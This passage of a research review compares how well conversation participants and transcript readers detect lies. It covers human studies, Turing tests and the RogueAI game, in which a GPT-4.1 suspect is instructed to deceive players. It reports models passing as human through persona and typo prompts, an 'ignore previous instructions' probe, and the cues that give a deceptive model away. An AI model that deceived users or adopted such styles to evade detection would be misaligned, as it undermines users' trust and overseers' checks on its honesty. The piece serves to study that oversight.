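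In the five experiments that measured trust, partners judged speakers to be more truthful than observers did, by 0.26 standard deviations (p < 0.0001). Five experiments is a small number, but all the theories of participation predict this direction except truth-default theory, in which trust depends on triggers instead of roles.

Bond and DePaulo then compared averages across the whole literature, including the many studies that used only one kind of judge. They also used a regression to adjust these averages for medium, motivation, preparation, the judges' expertise and previous exposure to the speaker, and whether the researchers had edited the statements.

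| | Speaker not in a conversation | Judged by conversation partner | Judged by third-party observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" verdicts | 54.5% | 65.3% | 55.5% |
| "True" verdicts, adjusted | 57.6% | 61.6% | 56.3% |
| Correct verdicts | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.1% |
| Correct verdicts, adjusted | 52.6% | 52.8% | 54.0% |

Partners are again clearly more trusting than observers, though the adjustment reduces the difference from about ten percentage points to five. In this comparison, partners are also less accurate, by somewhat more than one percentage point.

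Observers did slightly better with speakers in conversation than judges did with speakers who were alone or talking to somebody who only listened. If liars improve through feedback, lies told in conversation should be harder to detect for observers as well as participants. The comparison shows no sign of this effect, but it can't rule out adaptation because the studies were different and used different lies.

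### Why the two comparisons disagree about accuracy

When researchers assign some people to talk and others to watch in a single study, little else should differ between the groups. But when a reviewer compares studies that used partners with studies that used observers, the studies may also differ in who lied, what they lied about, why, and how the researchers recorded the verdicts. Bond and DePaulo could adjust only for the features they had coded.

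One possible confounder they did not adjust for is the number of judgements each person makes. A conversation partner usually judges one person, whereas an observer may watch a long series of clips knowing that the exercise is about deception. That practice at being suspicious would make observers look less trusting than partners even if watching itself had no effect, and it might also improve their accuracy.

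Greater trust could lower percent correct even if discrimination stayed the same, but the effect is too small to explain the gap. For a judge with the average d′ of 0.24, in a study where half the statements are lies, raising the share of "true" verdicts from the observers' 55.5% to the partners' 65.3% lowers percent correct by only about 0.3 points. The actual gap is 1.8 points before adjustment and 1.2 after. The remainder reflects either a real difference in discrimination or some other difference between the studies.

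Experiments that varied whether a judge took part in the conversation or only observed it are better evidence about the effect of participation, because they hold more constant. There are few of them, though, and few studies used partners as judges. Only 18 groups of judges contributed to the partners' percent correct, compared with 189 for observers. Partners may be slightly less accurate than observers, but the difference would have to appear when researchers compare judges of different conversations and disappear when they compare judges of the same conversations, which is the pattern a confound normally produces. For trust, both kinds of comparison point in the same direction.

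These experiments don't show how well an observer with plenty of time would do. The judges gave their verdicts on the spot, and Bond and DePaulo excluded judges who worked from systematic codings of a video they could replay. They regard the reliance on immediate judgments as a serious limitation of the field. When people describe how they discovered a lie in real life, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They cite physical evidence or information from someone else, obtained days, weeks or even months later. The observers in these experiments lacked the time and outside evidence that third parties usually have.

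Extra information about the speaker can help judges. In 21 experimental comparisons, judges who had already seen the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for judges who hadn't. This difference is larger than any Bond and DePaulo found between the roles. Across studies, judges familiar with the speaker also gave more "true" verdicts, so long acquaintance may make a judge both better informed and more inclined to believe the speaker.

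### Truths, lies and the even split

Of the 384 groups of judges in the meta-analysis, 343 judged exactly as many lies as truths, which is an artificial balance. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data in light of truth-default theory and focuses on what this even split implies.

The veracity effect is the finding that people judge truths more accurately than lies. Levine attributes it to truth bias and credits the idea to Hee Sun Park. Because of this effect, average accuracy across truths and lies describes neither, and an accuracy score measured at one proportion of lies does not carry over to another. Bond and DePaulo made a similar point in 2006, when they estimated that the typical judge would be right about 60% of the time where almost nobody lies and 48% of the time where almost everybody does.

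The base rate matters even more when comparing roles, because partners and observers differ mainly in trust. If half the statements are lies, the unadjusted averages for partners and observers imply roughly the rates below. (They are only approximate, because the figures for trust and for accuracy come from somewhat different sets of studies.)

| | Conversation partners | Third-party observers |
|---|---|---|
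| Truths accepted | 68% | 60% |
| Lies caught | 37% | 49% |
| Correct overall, half the statements lies | 52% | 54% |
| Correct overall, 5% of the statements lies | 66% | 59% |

Observers score slightly higher than partners when half the statements are lies. Partners lead by seven points at a base rate of 5%, though they still catch fewer lies. With these rates, partners would score higher whenever fewer than about 41% of the statements were lies. The claim that observers are better lie detectors therefore depends on a proportion of lies that researchers chose for convenience.

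The even split between lies and truths also makes accusations look more accurate than they would be if lies were rarer. In studies with equal numbers of each, 56% of "lie" verdicts were correct. If the same judges heard one lie for every nineteen truths, only about 6% of their "lie" verdicts would be correct, barely above the 5% expected from accusing people at random. This applies equally to partners and observers.

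### Weak cues or bad judges

Both roles perform so poorly that it is natural to ask whether people are looking for the wrong things. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested this against the alternative that there is little to find. They used the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which a judge sees the truth only indirectly, through behaviour that is more or less closely connected with it. Leaving aside a term for anything the measured behaviour misses, the model makes accuracy the product of three quantities:

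accuracy ≈ match × predictability × consistency

Predictability is how well a speaker's behaviour predicts whether they are lying. Consistency is how closely judges' verdicts follow that behaviour. Match is how closely the behaviour that leads judges to say "lie" resembles the behaviour that accompanies lying. If match is 0.9, predictability 0.3 and consistency 0.8, multiplying them gives an accuracy, expressed as a correlation, of about 0.22, close to the average in Bond and DePaulo's review. Teaching judges exactly which cues to use would raise match to 1 but accuracy only to 0.24, whereas doubling predictability would raise accuracy to 0.43.

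The numbers in that example are invented, but Hartwig and Bond found a similar pattern in real data. Across 153 samples, people tended to judge that speakers were lying if they seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). People commonly say they watch for eye contact, but its correlation with their verdicts was only −0.15. The cues that made speakers seem deceptive very closely matched the cues that went with real deception, so judges seldom relied on the wrong ones. Their accuracy was limited because liars and truth-tellers behaved so much alike.

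This finding weakens the double-standard account's claim that a false stereotype of the tormented liar misleads judges. People do hold that stereotype, but it seems to influence what they say about lying more than how they judge it. The finding also casts doubt on the idea that poor choice of cues generally explains any deficit among participants, although Buller and colleagues did observe differences in cue use in their experiment.

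Weak cues also make differences between the roles hard to detect. Suppose half the statements are lies and taking part in the conversation reduces a neutral judge's d′ by a quarter, from 0.24 to 0.18. The judge's accuracy would fall only from 54.8% to 53.6%, and a study would need thousands of judgements to measure a change that small. The experiments can rule out a large effect of participation on discrimination, but perhaps only because people could barely tell lies from truths in either role.

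Financial incentives don't change observers' accuracy much. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, students recorded 200 videos in which they told the truth or lied about a news event. The researchers paid the students to be convincing and paid online viewers to guess correctly, but the viewers still did not do much better than chance. The students had expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, so they greatly overestimated how easily viewers would detect their lies.

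### Transcripts and text chat

Observers who read only a transcript are the most relevant to judging AI conversations. In Bond and DePaulo's review, transcript readers did not differ significantly in accuracy from people with audiovisual recordings, but in five experimental comparisons they judged statements to be less truthful by 0.32 standard deviations.

So partners trust speakers more than observers do, and observers with a recording trust them more than readers do. The sum of these two differences, more than half a standard deviation, is not a reliable estimate of the gap in trust between partners and readers, because the differences come from separate small sets of experiments, and possibly none of these compared partners with readers directly. A more recent replication, *I told you so*, found no significant effect of presentation format on either discrimination or credibility. The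 evidence for equal accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that readers are more suspicious.

In text chat, a participant may also have only the words to judge by. In *Deception, Detection, Demeanor, and Truth Bias in Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Communication*, Van Swol, Braun and Kolb had pairs of people play an ultimatum game, either face to face or by text chat. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. The recipient didn't know how much money there was, so the proposer could lie about it. Recipients were more suspicious of proposers whose demeanour seemed dishonest to them.

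In another experiment, pairs discussed a social issue in the same room or by instant messaging, and some people were told to misrepresent their opinion. Their partners weren't warned that anyone might lie. The medium did not affect the partners' accuracy or truth bias. If people are as trusting by text as face to face, then the trust that comes with taking part in a conversation can't depend on shared posture, nods and eye contact. But both experiments varied the medium and kept the judge in the conversation, so they can't show how much of that trust comes from participating.

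An economic experiment comes closer to showing what conversation can contribute. Receivers had to pick the better of several senders, who had reasons to oversell themselves. Some receivers got one free-form text message from each sender, and others could chat with each sender separately. Those who could chat chose the better sender substantially more often than chance, while those who got only a message did no better than chance. Chatting tended to produce information that was more precise and pointed consistently towards one choice. Receivers who had such information did well whether or not they could chat.

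The last result suggests that the benefit came from the answers to the questions rather than from the experience of talking. If so, someone reading the chat afterwards should be able to use those answers just as well, but would still depend on the participant to have asked for them.

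## Interviews designed to expose lies

Ordinary questioning often fails to produce answers that help anyone judge a speaker's honesty, whether they took part in the conversation or read it later. Levine's *Active Deception Detection* (2014), a review of interview methods, concludes that people who merely talk with a speaker or ask questions judge about as accurately as people who only watch. Examiners can be much more accurate if they have a method that draws different answers from liars than from honest people.

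### Diagnostic questions

Questioning can make a speaker more believable without making the judge more accurate. Levine calls this the probing effect in *Deception and Deception Detection*. People are more likely to believe the same answer if they have heard someone question the speaker. Hearing the questions is enough, so the effect can mislead observers as well as questioners. A transcript full of mild challenges may look like proof of scrutiny even if none of them could have exposed a lie.

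Levine, Blair and Clare (2014), in *Diagnostic Utility*, tested how much the choice of questions affects judges' accuracy. They wrote sets of questions that they expected to help or hinder judges, and ran six experiments. In the first three, useful questions brought both students and experienced judges above 70% accuracy. The last experiment compared three sets of questions, and accuracy ranged from 32% to 73%. By comparison, the accuracy of participants and observers differed by less than two percentage points in Bond and DePaulo's review.

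A score of 32% means that the answers misled the judges. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) reports Levine's explanation that this can happen when a badly designed question makes honest people nervous and unsure, and observers mistake their struggle to answer for a sign of lying. In two of the six experiments, the questions misled federal investigators but not students. Experience may have taught the investigators to read too much into awkward answers. If so, hiring an expert to review a poor interview could make the judgments less accurate.

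As truth-default theory predicts, background knowledge helps observers too. Social Science Space mentions a 2001 study in which students watching interviews improved from near chance to 69% accuracy when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus. Without such knowledge, replacing the human observer with an AI model doesn't seem to help much. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged people's statements. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, for statements about feelings towards friends. Newer models may do better, but they would still have only the answers someone else obtained.

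### How the strategic use of evidence works

Hartwig and her colleagues in Sweden developed a method called the strategic use of evidence, or SUE, for interviewers who already know something about the case. The interviewer withholds the evidence, asks the suspect for a free account, and then asks specific questions that bear on the evidence without revealing it. The interviewer discloses the evidence only at the end and compares it with the suspect's answers.

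Police often begin an interrogation by presenting the evidence, so a guilty suspect learns which facts the story has to fit. Hartwig cites a 1996 analysis of 182 American interrogations, which typically began this way.

In one of Hartwig's experiments, some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while others had to touch the briefcase as part of an innocent errand there. For each student, the interviewer had fingerprints from the briefcase and a witness who had seen the student in the shop. Both pieces of evidence applied to guilty and innocent students, so neither was enough on its own to show who had stolen the money.

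An interviewer might begin by asking a guilty student to describe her afternoon, without interrupting her. She says that she walked around town and went home. The interviewer asks whether she went into any shops, and she mentions a bookshop. The interviewer then asks whether she was in the shop where the money disappeared that day, and whether she saw or touched a briefcase. She says no to both. The interviewer then brings up the witness and the fingerprints and asks her to explain them. She can say that she forgot, but she has already denied the two facts that connect her with the theft.

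An innocent student would probably have mentioned the shop in her free account and, when asked, agreed that she had moved a briefcase, so her story would have fit the evidence before she knew there was any. If the interviewer had begun by mentioning the fingerprints, the guilty student could have told the same story about moving the briefcase, and the interviewer would have had to judge her by her manner.

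Bayes' rule shows what the interviewer gains by waiting. Let L be the share of guilty people who give a certain answer, divided by the share of innocent people who give it. Then

odds of guilt after the answer = odds of guilt before it × L.

As an invented example, suppose that 60% of guilty students deny having been in the shop when they don't know about the witness, and that 5% of innocent students also deny it because they misremember or misunderstand. L, the ratio of these rates, is then 12. If half of the students questioned are guilty, a denial raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 92%. If only one in twenty is guilty, a denial raises it from 5% to 39%, which justifies further investigation but not a verdict. If the interviewer mentions the witness first, perhaps 5% of both groups will still deny having been there. L is then 1, and a denial no longer helps distinguish guilty students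 from innocent ones. The value of the question therefore depends on what the student knows when asked.

The method works because guilty and innocent people prepare differently. In a later experiment by Hartwig, 60.5% of the liars said they had gone into the interview with a strategy, compared with 37.5% of the truth-tellers. The liars' strategies included preparing an alibi and keeping the story consistent. The innocent suspects mostly planned to tell what had happened, apparently trusting that their innocence would show. An innocent person who lacks that trust and hides having been near the scene could look as guilty as the thief.

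Interviewers also need evidence that the suspect doesn't know they have. In the United Kingdom, the law can require police to disclose evidence before an interview, which gives a guilty suspect time to work it into a story. For some lies, such as lies about opinions, there may be no outside evidence. Leal, Vrij and colleagues study a different kind of diagnostic question for these cases in *Assessing lying about opinions through extending the devil's advocate interview protocol*. The interviewer asks for reasons supporting the stated opinion and then for reasons against it. Someone who holds the opinion should have more to say in its favour, whereas a liar argues for their real view only when asked for reasons against the stated one.

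### Trained interviewers and untrained viewers

In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006) tested whether police could learn the method. Half of 82 police trainees received about three hours of training, in which they learned to pick out the incriminating facts in a case file, plan questions about them and wait until the end of the interview to disclose them. If a witness had seen the suspect's car near the scene, for example, they would ask whether the suspect owned a car, what it looked like, whether the suspect had used it that day, and where. The training did not cover how liars behave. Each of the 82 trainees then interviewed one suspect in a mock theft.

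The trained interviewers judged 35 of 41 cases correctly (85.4%), and the untrained interviewers judged 23 of 41 correctly (56.1%). The trained interviewers were equally accurate with liars and truth-tellers, which implies a d′ of about 2.1. The untrained interviewers' accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, assuming they had no bias toward either verdict.

Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, while truth-tellers' answers were equally consistent with the evidence whether or not the interviewer was trained. Trained interviewers were also more likely to judge that a suspect was lying when the suspect's answers conflicted with the evidence. Among untrained interviewers, there was no significant connection between these conflicts and judgments of lying.

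Observers can benefit from better questions too. In the earlier briefcase experiment, Hartwig's team conducted the interviews themselves and showed the videos to 116 students. Viewers were right 61.7% of the time when the interviewer disclosed the evidence late and 42.9% when it was disclosed early. With late disclosure, viewers caught 67.6% of the lies and accepted 53.8% of the truths, a d′ of about 0.55. That is more than double the average in Bond and DePaulo's review, although these viewers had no training and no control over the questions. The more a suspect omitted or contradicted the evidence, the more likely viewers were to judge that the suspect was lying. With only about 60 verdicts in each group, the true benefit of late disclosure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 37 percentage points.

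The gap between 85.4% and 61.7% shouldn't be attributed to being the interviewer alone, because the trained interviewers had also learned what to look for and asked more refined questions than the questions in the videos. A fair test would show recordings of the trained interviewers' own conversations to observers, including some with the same training. Hartwig's experiments didn't include this comparison.

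Later research supports the mechanism, but the size of the effect is less certain. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects (2020)* found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more than innocent ones do, and that they contradict it more when interviewers disclose it late or gradually than when they disclose it early. It also found signs that small studies had inflated some estimates, and recommended considerable caution about the size of the effects. In a newer experiment, *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength (2024)*, late disclosure again produced more contradictions, both with the evidence and within the suspect's own account.

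These studies counted contradictions, which help only if a judge notices them and interprets them correctly. The results for judges are less consistent. *Improving Professional Observers' Veracity Judgements by Tactical Interviewing* (Sandham, Dando and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which American officers with SUE training scored 65% and untrained officers 43%. The trained officers still scored about 20 points lower than the Swedish trainees.

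### Revealing the evidence piece by piece

Sandham and colleagues also report an experiment in which late disclosure failed outright. In a computer game, some players bought materials to build part of an Olympic stadium. Others, playing terrorists, bought materials to blow it up and later had to pass themselves off as builders. One specialist interviewed all 151 players, with an average of about 12 pieces of evidence on each. Thirty serving police officers then each watched 12 of the recorded interviews.

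The interviewer disclosed all the evidence at the start, disclosed it all near the end, or used a method called the tactical use of evidence. In this method, the suspect first gives a free account, and the interviewer then raises one piece of evidence at a time. The suspect has to explain each piece, and the interviewer challenges or accepts the explanation before going on to the next.

Dando and Bull (2011) had already compared these methods using police officers trained to conduct the interviews, and a 2015 experiment had shown recordings to members of the public. The table gives the percentages of liars and truth-tellers each group judged correctly, as reported by Sandham and colleagues.

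| Disclosure of evidence | Trained interviewers: liars / truth-tellers | Lay viewers: liars / truth-tellers | Police viewers: liars / truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece by piece | 67 / 74 | 66 / 76 | 67 / 70 |
| Late, all at once | 54 / 42 | 54 / 44 | 59 / 41 |
| Early, all at once | 53 / 47 | 50 / 48 | 50 / 45 |

The interview method made far more difference than whether the judge conducted the interview or watched it. Viewers of piece-by-piece interviews did about as well as trained interviewers using that method. The comparison isn't yoked, because the police viewers watched a single specialist's interviews rather than those that Dando and Bull's officers conducted. Still, the figures show little sign of a large advantage from asking the questions oneself.

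The police viewers couldn't tell liars from truth-tellers when the evidence was disclosed late. They judged about 59% of each group to be lying, a d′ of zero. Sandham and colleagues suggest that honest players, having given what they thought was a convincing account, couldn't respond properly to so much evidence at once at the end. Viewers also had to remember the whole account until the evidence appeared.

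Late disclosure may have worked better in Hartwig's experiment because viewers only had to keep track of a witness and some fingerprints, rather than a dozen facts about shops, routes and purchases. If memory was the problem, a transcript reader should have less trouble than someone watching a video, because the reader can go back and compare each answer with the evidence. Rereading wouldn't help, though, if the interviewer never gave an honest speaker the chance to explain an apparent contradiction.

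The piece-by-piece results need replication by other researchers, since Dando and Bull helped develop the method and also co-authored Sandham's study. The police viewers were most confident after early disclosure, when they were right only 48% of the time. Sandham and colleagues think the viewers were confident because the format felt familiar. So even if the method's advantage turns out to be smaller, an observer's confidence in a verdict is a poor measure of whether the interview contained anything diagnostic.

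### Expert interviewers and confessions

The highest scores come from interviews that aimed to get a confession. *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) used a difficult quiz with cash prizes. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes the procedure. Each student played with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The experimenter left the room, so the student had a chance to look at the answers. An expert interrogator then questioned the student for about four minutes.

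The expert asked how the students had known the answers they got right, and how somebody might cheat. The expert also said that the partner would be interviewed next and asked what the partner was likely to say. A student who had cheated couldn't know whether the partner would admit it, so this question put pressure on liars, much as undisclosed evidence does, while honest students had less to fear.

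The expert judged all 33 students correctly, and 136 other students who watched the tapes scored 79.1%. In a second experiment, five American federal agents, each using their own style, conducted 89 interviews lasting 3 to 18 minutes. They correctly judged whether cheating had occurred in 97.8% of the interviews and who had done it in 95.5%. Thirty-four students who watched a random sample of 36 interviews scored 93.6%, about four points below the agents. The students could do this well without asking questions because the agents had already drawn out the information and the tapes preserved it.

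Most of that information consisted of confessions. All four cheaters in the first experiment confessed, and the interviewers in the second obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating. Nobody confessed falsely. A judge in the second experiment who said "cheating" only after a confession would have been right in 83 of the 89 interviews, or 93.3%. The agents were right in 87, so they gained little, if anything, from reading people's behaviour or weighing their answers. If the tapes included the confessions, those would be enough to explain the viewers' 93.6% accuracy.

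The first experiment's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because only 4 of the 33 students cheated and calling everyone honest would have been right 88% of the time. If the tapes contained the same proportion of cheaters, the student viewers would have done better by never accusing anyone. The second experiment is stronger evidence, because cheating occurred in 45% of the games and the same strategy would have been right only 55% of the time.

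Vrij, Meissner and Kassin (2015) criticized the experiments in *Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions*. Levine and Blair (2018) write in *Accurate expert deception detection* that these critics dismissed the results as an artefact of the method and said the task was so easy that anybody could have done it perfectly. Levine and Blair reply that high accuracy is possible when what people say is informative in context and the interviewer is free to seek an honest confession, and that these conditions are common outside the laboratory.

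The experiments show that a short interview can produce information good enough for almost anyone to use, but no novices conducted interviews for comparison, so it's unclear how much the experts' skill contributed. There were only six experts, and both experiments used the same kind of cheating. The five agents used different styles and none scored below 94.7%, which could mean either that they shared a real skill or that most cheaters would have confessed to anyone who asked firmly. Confessing to cheating in a quiz also has much milder consequences than confessing to a crime.

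The risk of false confessions is harder to dismiss. The expert in the first experiment was trained in the Reid technique, an American method for obtaining confessions. He threatened an investigation if a student had cheated to sabotage the study, but added that cheating for the money wouldn't be so bad. Hartwig says that offering a more and a less acceptable version of the offence is a standard part of the technique. Hartwig also criticizes its promoters for claiming, without evidence, that it cannot lead innocent people to confess. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) review research on the interrogation tactics that produce false confessions and on the people most vulnerable to them.

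In Levine's two experiments, none of the 78 interviews that followed games without cheating produced a false confession, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. A rate that high would matter little if half of the speakers were lying, but it could matter a great deal if few were. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people had cheated, and the cheaters confessed as often as the students who cheated in the experiments. About 43 would confess truthfully, and a 4% false confession rate among the other 950 people would add 38 false confessions. An observer who treated every confession as proof would be wrong about almost half of them, and could do better only by checking them against evidence from outside the interview.

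## People questioning AI systems and people reading the transcripts

Experiments on human lies suggest that taking part in a conversation makes people more trusting but not clearly worse at telling lies from truths. There is much less evidence about conversations with AI systems. The most direct comparison between people who question a model and people who read the conversation afterwards comes from the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a test of machine intelligence. An interrogator exchanges text messages with an unseen witness and then decides whether the witness is a person or a machine.

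### The displaced Turing test

People can also judge a Turing test by reading the transcript afterwards. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, call this a displaced Turing test, because the judge isn't there to question the witness. In their first study of it, with Taylor in 2024, the interrogators were right 64.8% of the time, while 109 people who read 500 of the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time, no better than guessing.

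This gap of 16 percentage points is far larger than the difference of less than two points that Bond and DePaulo found between participants and observers of human lies. But there are several reasons to doubt that reading caused it. The interrogators and the readers came from different populations. The researchers chose the transcripts partly by the interrogators' verdicts, which may have made them easier or harder to judge than an ordinary set. Interrogators could also end a conversation once they felt sure, which may have left the transcript too short for a reader with different doubts.

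In the 2025 experiment, Rathi and colleagues drew the interrogators and the readers from the same population of undergraduates and ran both halves of the study over the same period. The interrogators played 616 games, 395 with an AI witness and 221 with a human one. Fifty readers then judged 50 transcripts each. The researchers also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that had played most of the AI witnesses. In the last column of the table, which is calculated from the others, an AI witness judged to be AI counts as a hit and a human judged to be AI counts as a false alarm.

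| Judge | AI witnesses identified | Human witnesses recognized | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators | 60% | 71% | 64% | 0.81 |
| Transcript readers | 53% | 73% | 60% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, from transcripts | 25% | 92% | 49% | 0.73 |

The gap between interrogators and readers shrank to four points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.387). The two roles may still differ. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, so the interrogators could plausibly have been 13 points better than the readers or 5 points worse. The interrogators were right 64% of the time, but a judge who always answered "AI" would have done equally well, because 64% of the witnesses were AI systems.

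Unlike observers of human lies, the readers were, if anything, slightly more trusting than the interrogators. They judged about 56% of witnesses to be human, compared with 51% for the interrogators. This may be because the interrogators were trying to catch a machine and had no reason to be polite to it.

Rathi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was significantly worse than people at this task and less sensitive to the difference between humans and machines. Its percentage of correct answers was lower, but its d′, which measures that sensitivity, was about the same as the human readers'. Its accuracy was lower mainly because it judged 81% of witnesses to be human when only 36% were.

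A difference in population could easily produce a gap as large as the one in 2024. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen had interrogators chat with a human and a machine side by side for five minutes and pick the human. Interrogators picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to act like a particular kind of young person, in 65% of games when the human players were paid online workers, but in 45% when they were students at one university. The model's instructions differed slightly between the two groups. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that the students did better because they could ask each other about shared experiences and details of campus life. A reader from elsewhere might not recognize a good answer to such a question.

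### Why asking the questions helped so little

The interrogators in the 2025 experiment had advantages over readers. They could choose their questions and see how long each reply took, and they may also have paid closer attention. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the interrogators may not have known which questions would be most revealing. Hartwig's police officers seem to have had the same problem.

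The conversations in Jones and Bergen's experiment fit this explanation. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about human experience were among the least useful, perhaps because models are trained on a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. Those who did may simply have been better interrogators, so the tactics may not explain their success.

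Any of these questions that worked would also have helped the people reading the transcripts. That may be why the two groups in the 2025 experiment performed similarly, much as Levine's student viewers did almost as well as the federal agents they watched.

Readers of the transcripts agreed with the original interrogator's verdict 68% of the time, and agreed with one another somewhat more. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.43 between readers and interrogators and 0.54 among readers. The interrogators may have reacted to something missing from the transcript, such as the timing of replies or what they had hoped to learn from a question. If so, it did not make them much more accurate.

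Some deception worked about equally well on both groups. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, one version of GPT-4o had instructions to write casually and make spelling mistakes. Interrogators took it for a human 77% of the time, and readers did so 84% of the time, more often than they recognized real humans. Readers correctly identified ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 88% of the time, so they weren't just careless or credulous. Having a fresh reader review a conversation therefore doesn't protect against a model that has learned the right style.

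### Detecting a machine and detecting a lie

Turing-test experiments involve deception, because every AI witness tries to pass as human. Cameron Jones, who ran several of these experiments, told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models". But all the machines tell the same lie and none of the humans do, so a judge can detect it just by recognizing machine writing. A completely honest chatbot that said it was an AI would write in the same style.

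In a related test, *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment to test whether various AI systems could tell which conversation in each pair was with a human. The best performer was GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in the wording. It was right 89.4% of the time overall, but only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which doesn't write like a modern language model. GPTZero could score 89.4% without assessing whether anything a witness said was true or sincere.

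Human judges rely heavily on style too. When Jones and Bergen's interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's language, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase. Jones and Bergen told some models to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. These instructions raised the share of games that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won from 36% to 73%, although the model told the same lie with or without them.

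Unlike a Turing-test judge, a judge of model honesty has to separate honest statements from deceptive ones that come from the same model and may be in the same style, so knowing how machines write doesn't help. Turing-test results are therefore good evidence that people can lose little by reading a conversation instead of conducting it, but only weak evidence that this holds for judgements of honesty.

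Hager and colleagues' results also include a yoked comparison in which the readers were AI models. The human interrogators had chosen correctly in 54.6% of the 557 pairs. Reading the same conversations, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 75.9%. The AI judges had an advantage because they were newer than the AI witnesses and may have seen those models' writing in training. Both judges were much less accurate when the witness had the slang-using persona (59.0% for Claude and 57.6% for GPT-5.5), as were the interrogators (39.9%). Since no humans read these pairs, the comparison can't separate the effect of reading from the effect of being a recent AI model. The AI judges' higher accuracy may also not extend to speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine AI models judging spoken dialogues averaged 45.3%, while human evaluators scored 72.8%.

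Longer conversations don't seem to solve the interrogators' problem. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between conversation length and accuracy. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 15-minute conversations, and according to UC San Diego, models could still pass as human.

### RogueAI, a game with one deceptive model

An experiment can have people judge two copies of the same model, so that machine style is useless as a clue. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) did this with a detective game at an Italian science festival. Each player questioned two AI suspects, both played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, about an incident such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. One suspect had instructions to answer truthfully. The other was guilty and was allowed but not required to lie. The player could ask each suspect up to four questions and then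 had to choose which one to shut down.

Players chose the deceptive suspect in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. This is better than chance, with a margin of error of about five points either way. It is easier to interpret than many scores for lie detection, because players knew that exactly one suspect was deceptive. A general tendency to trust or distrust models couldn't raise or lower their accuracy. In a forced choice of this kind,

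accuracy = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion, the reverse of z. An accuracy of 56.6% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.24, the same as the average for human lies in Bond and DePaulo's review. The tasks are too different for the match to mean much, but it gives no sign that lies told by a model in a conversation are especially easy or hard to detect.

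None of the players' common strategies clearly helped. In about 65% of games, players asked both suspects much the same questions, but this made no significant difference. Players who asked about specific facts, such as timestamps or access logs, were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for those who didn't. Both suspects knew the shared facts of the case equally well, so these questions could not work like an interviewer's questions about evidence that a suspect doesn't know exists. Players also had no log to check the answers against.

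Players who directly accused a suspect were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for players who didn't. The difference falls just short of statistical significance on a simple calculation, so it may be due to chance. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the accusers had already made up their minds, and that an accusation lets a deceptive model produce a convincing denial. Using all eight questions didn't help either, as players who did so were right 56.4% of the time.

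Yet the answers contained useful clues. The deceptive suspect asked the player questions about three times as often as the truthful one, and 29.8% of its answers contained a hedge such as "perhaps", compared with 16.6% of the truthful suspect's. Its answers averaged 71 words, and the truthful suspect's averaged 75. A simple statistical classifier that used these features and the number of ellipses picked the deceptive suspect 75.6% of the time. Asking questions back was the best single clue. Jones and Bergen's interrogators also did relatively well when they based their verdicts on how a witness handled questions, for example when they complained that the witness always answered with another question.

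The classifier is a kind of transcript reader, since it had only the words of the answers and no control over the questions. But its result doesn't show that a human reader would beat the players. Candussio and colleagues trained it on games labelled with the right answer and tested it on other games from the same three scenarios, so it could learn that this model, under these instructions, tended to dodge questions when guilty. Players learned the right answer only after giving their verdict. A fairer comparison would first train both human players and human readers on the same labelled games.

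Candussio and colleagues also tried a much cruder rule, which was to choose the suspect that used fewer words. The rule was right 60.8% of the time, but they picked it after looking at the data, and its small lead over the players could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that players missed information available to them. A reader who didn't have to think of the next question might notice it, or might look for factual contradictions as the players did and miss it too.

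The clues may not apply outside the game. GPT-4.1 may have been evasive because guilty suspects talk that way in detective stories, which is the role-play problem that Smith and colleagues raise. If so, a model hiding a mistake in its own work might show no such signs. Both suspects also had instructions to persuade the player to shut down the other one, so even the truthful one was not much like an ordinary assistant.

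### Readers of Web of Lies and Hidden Agenda

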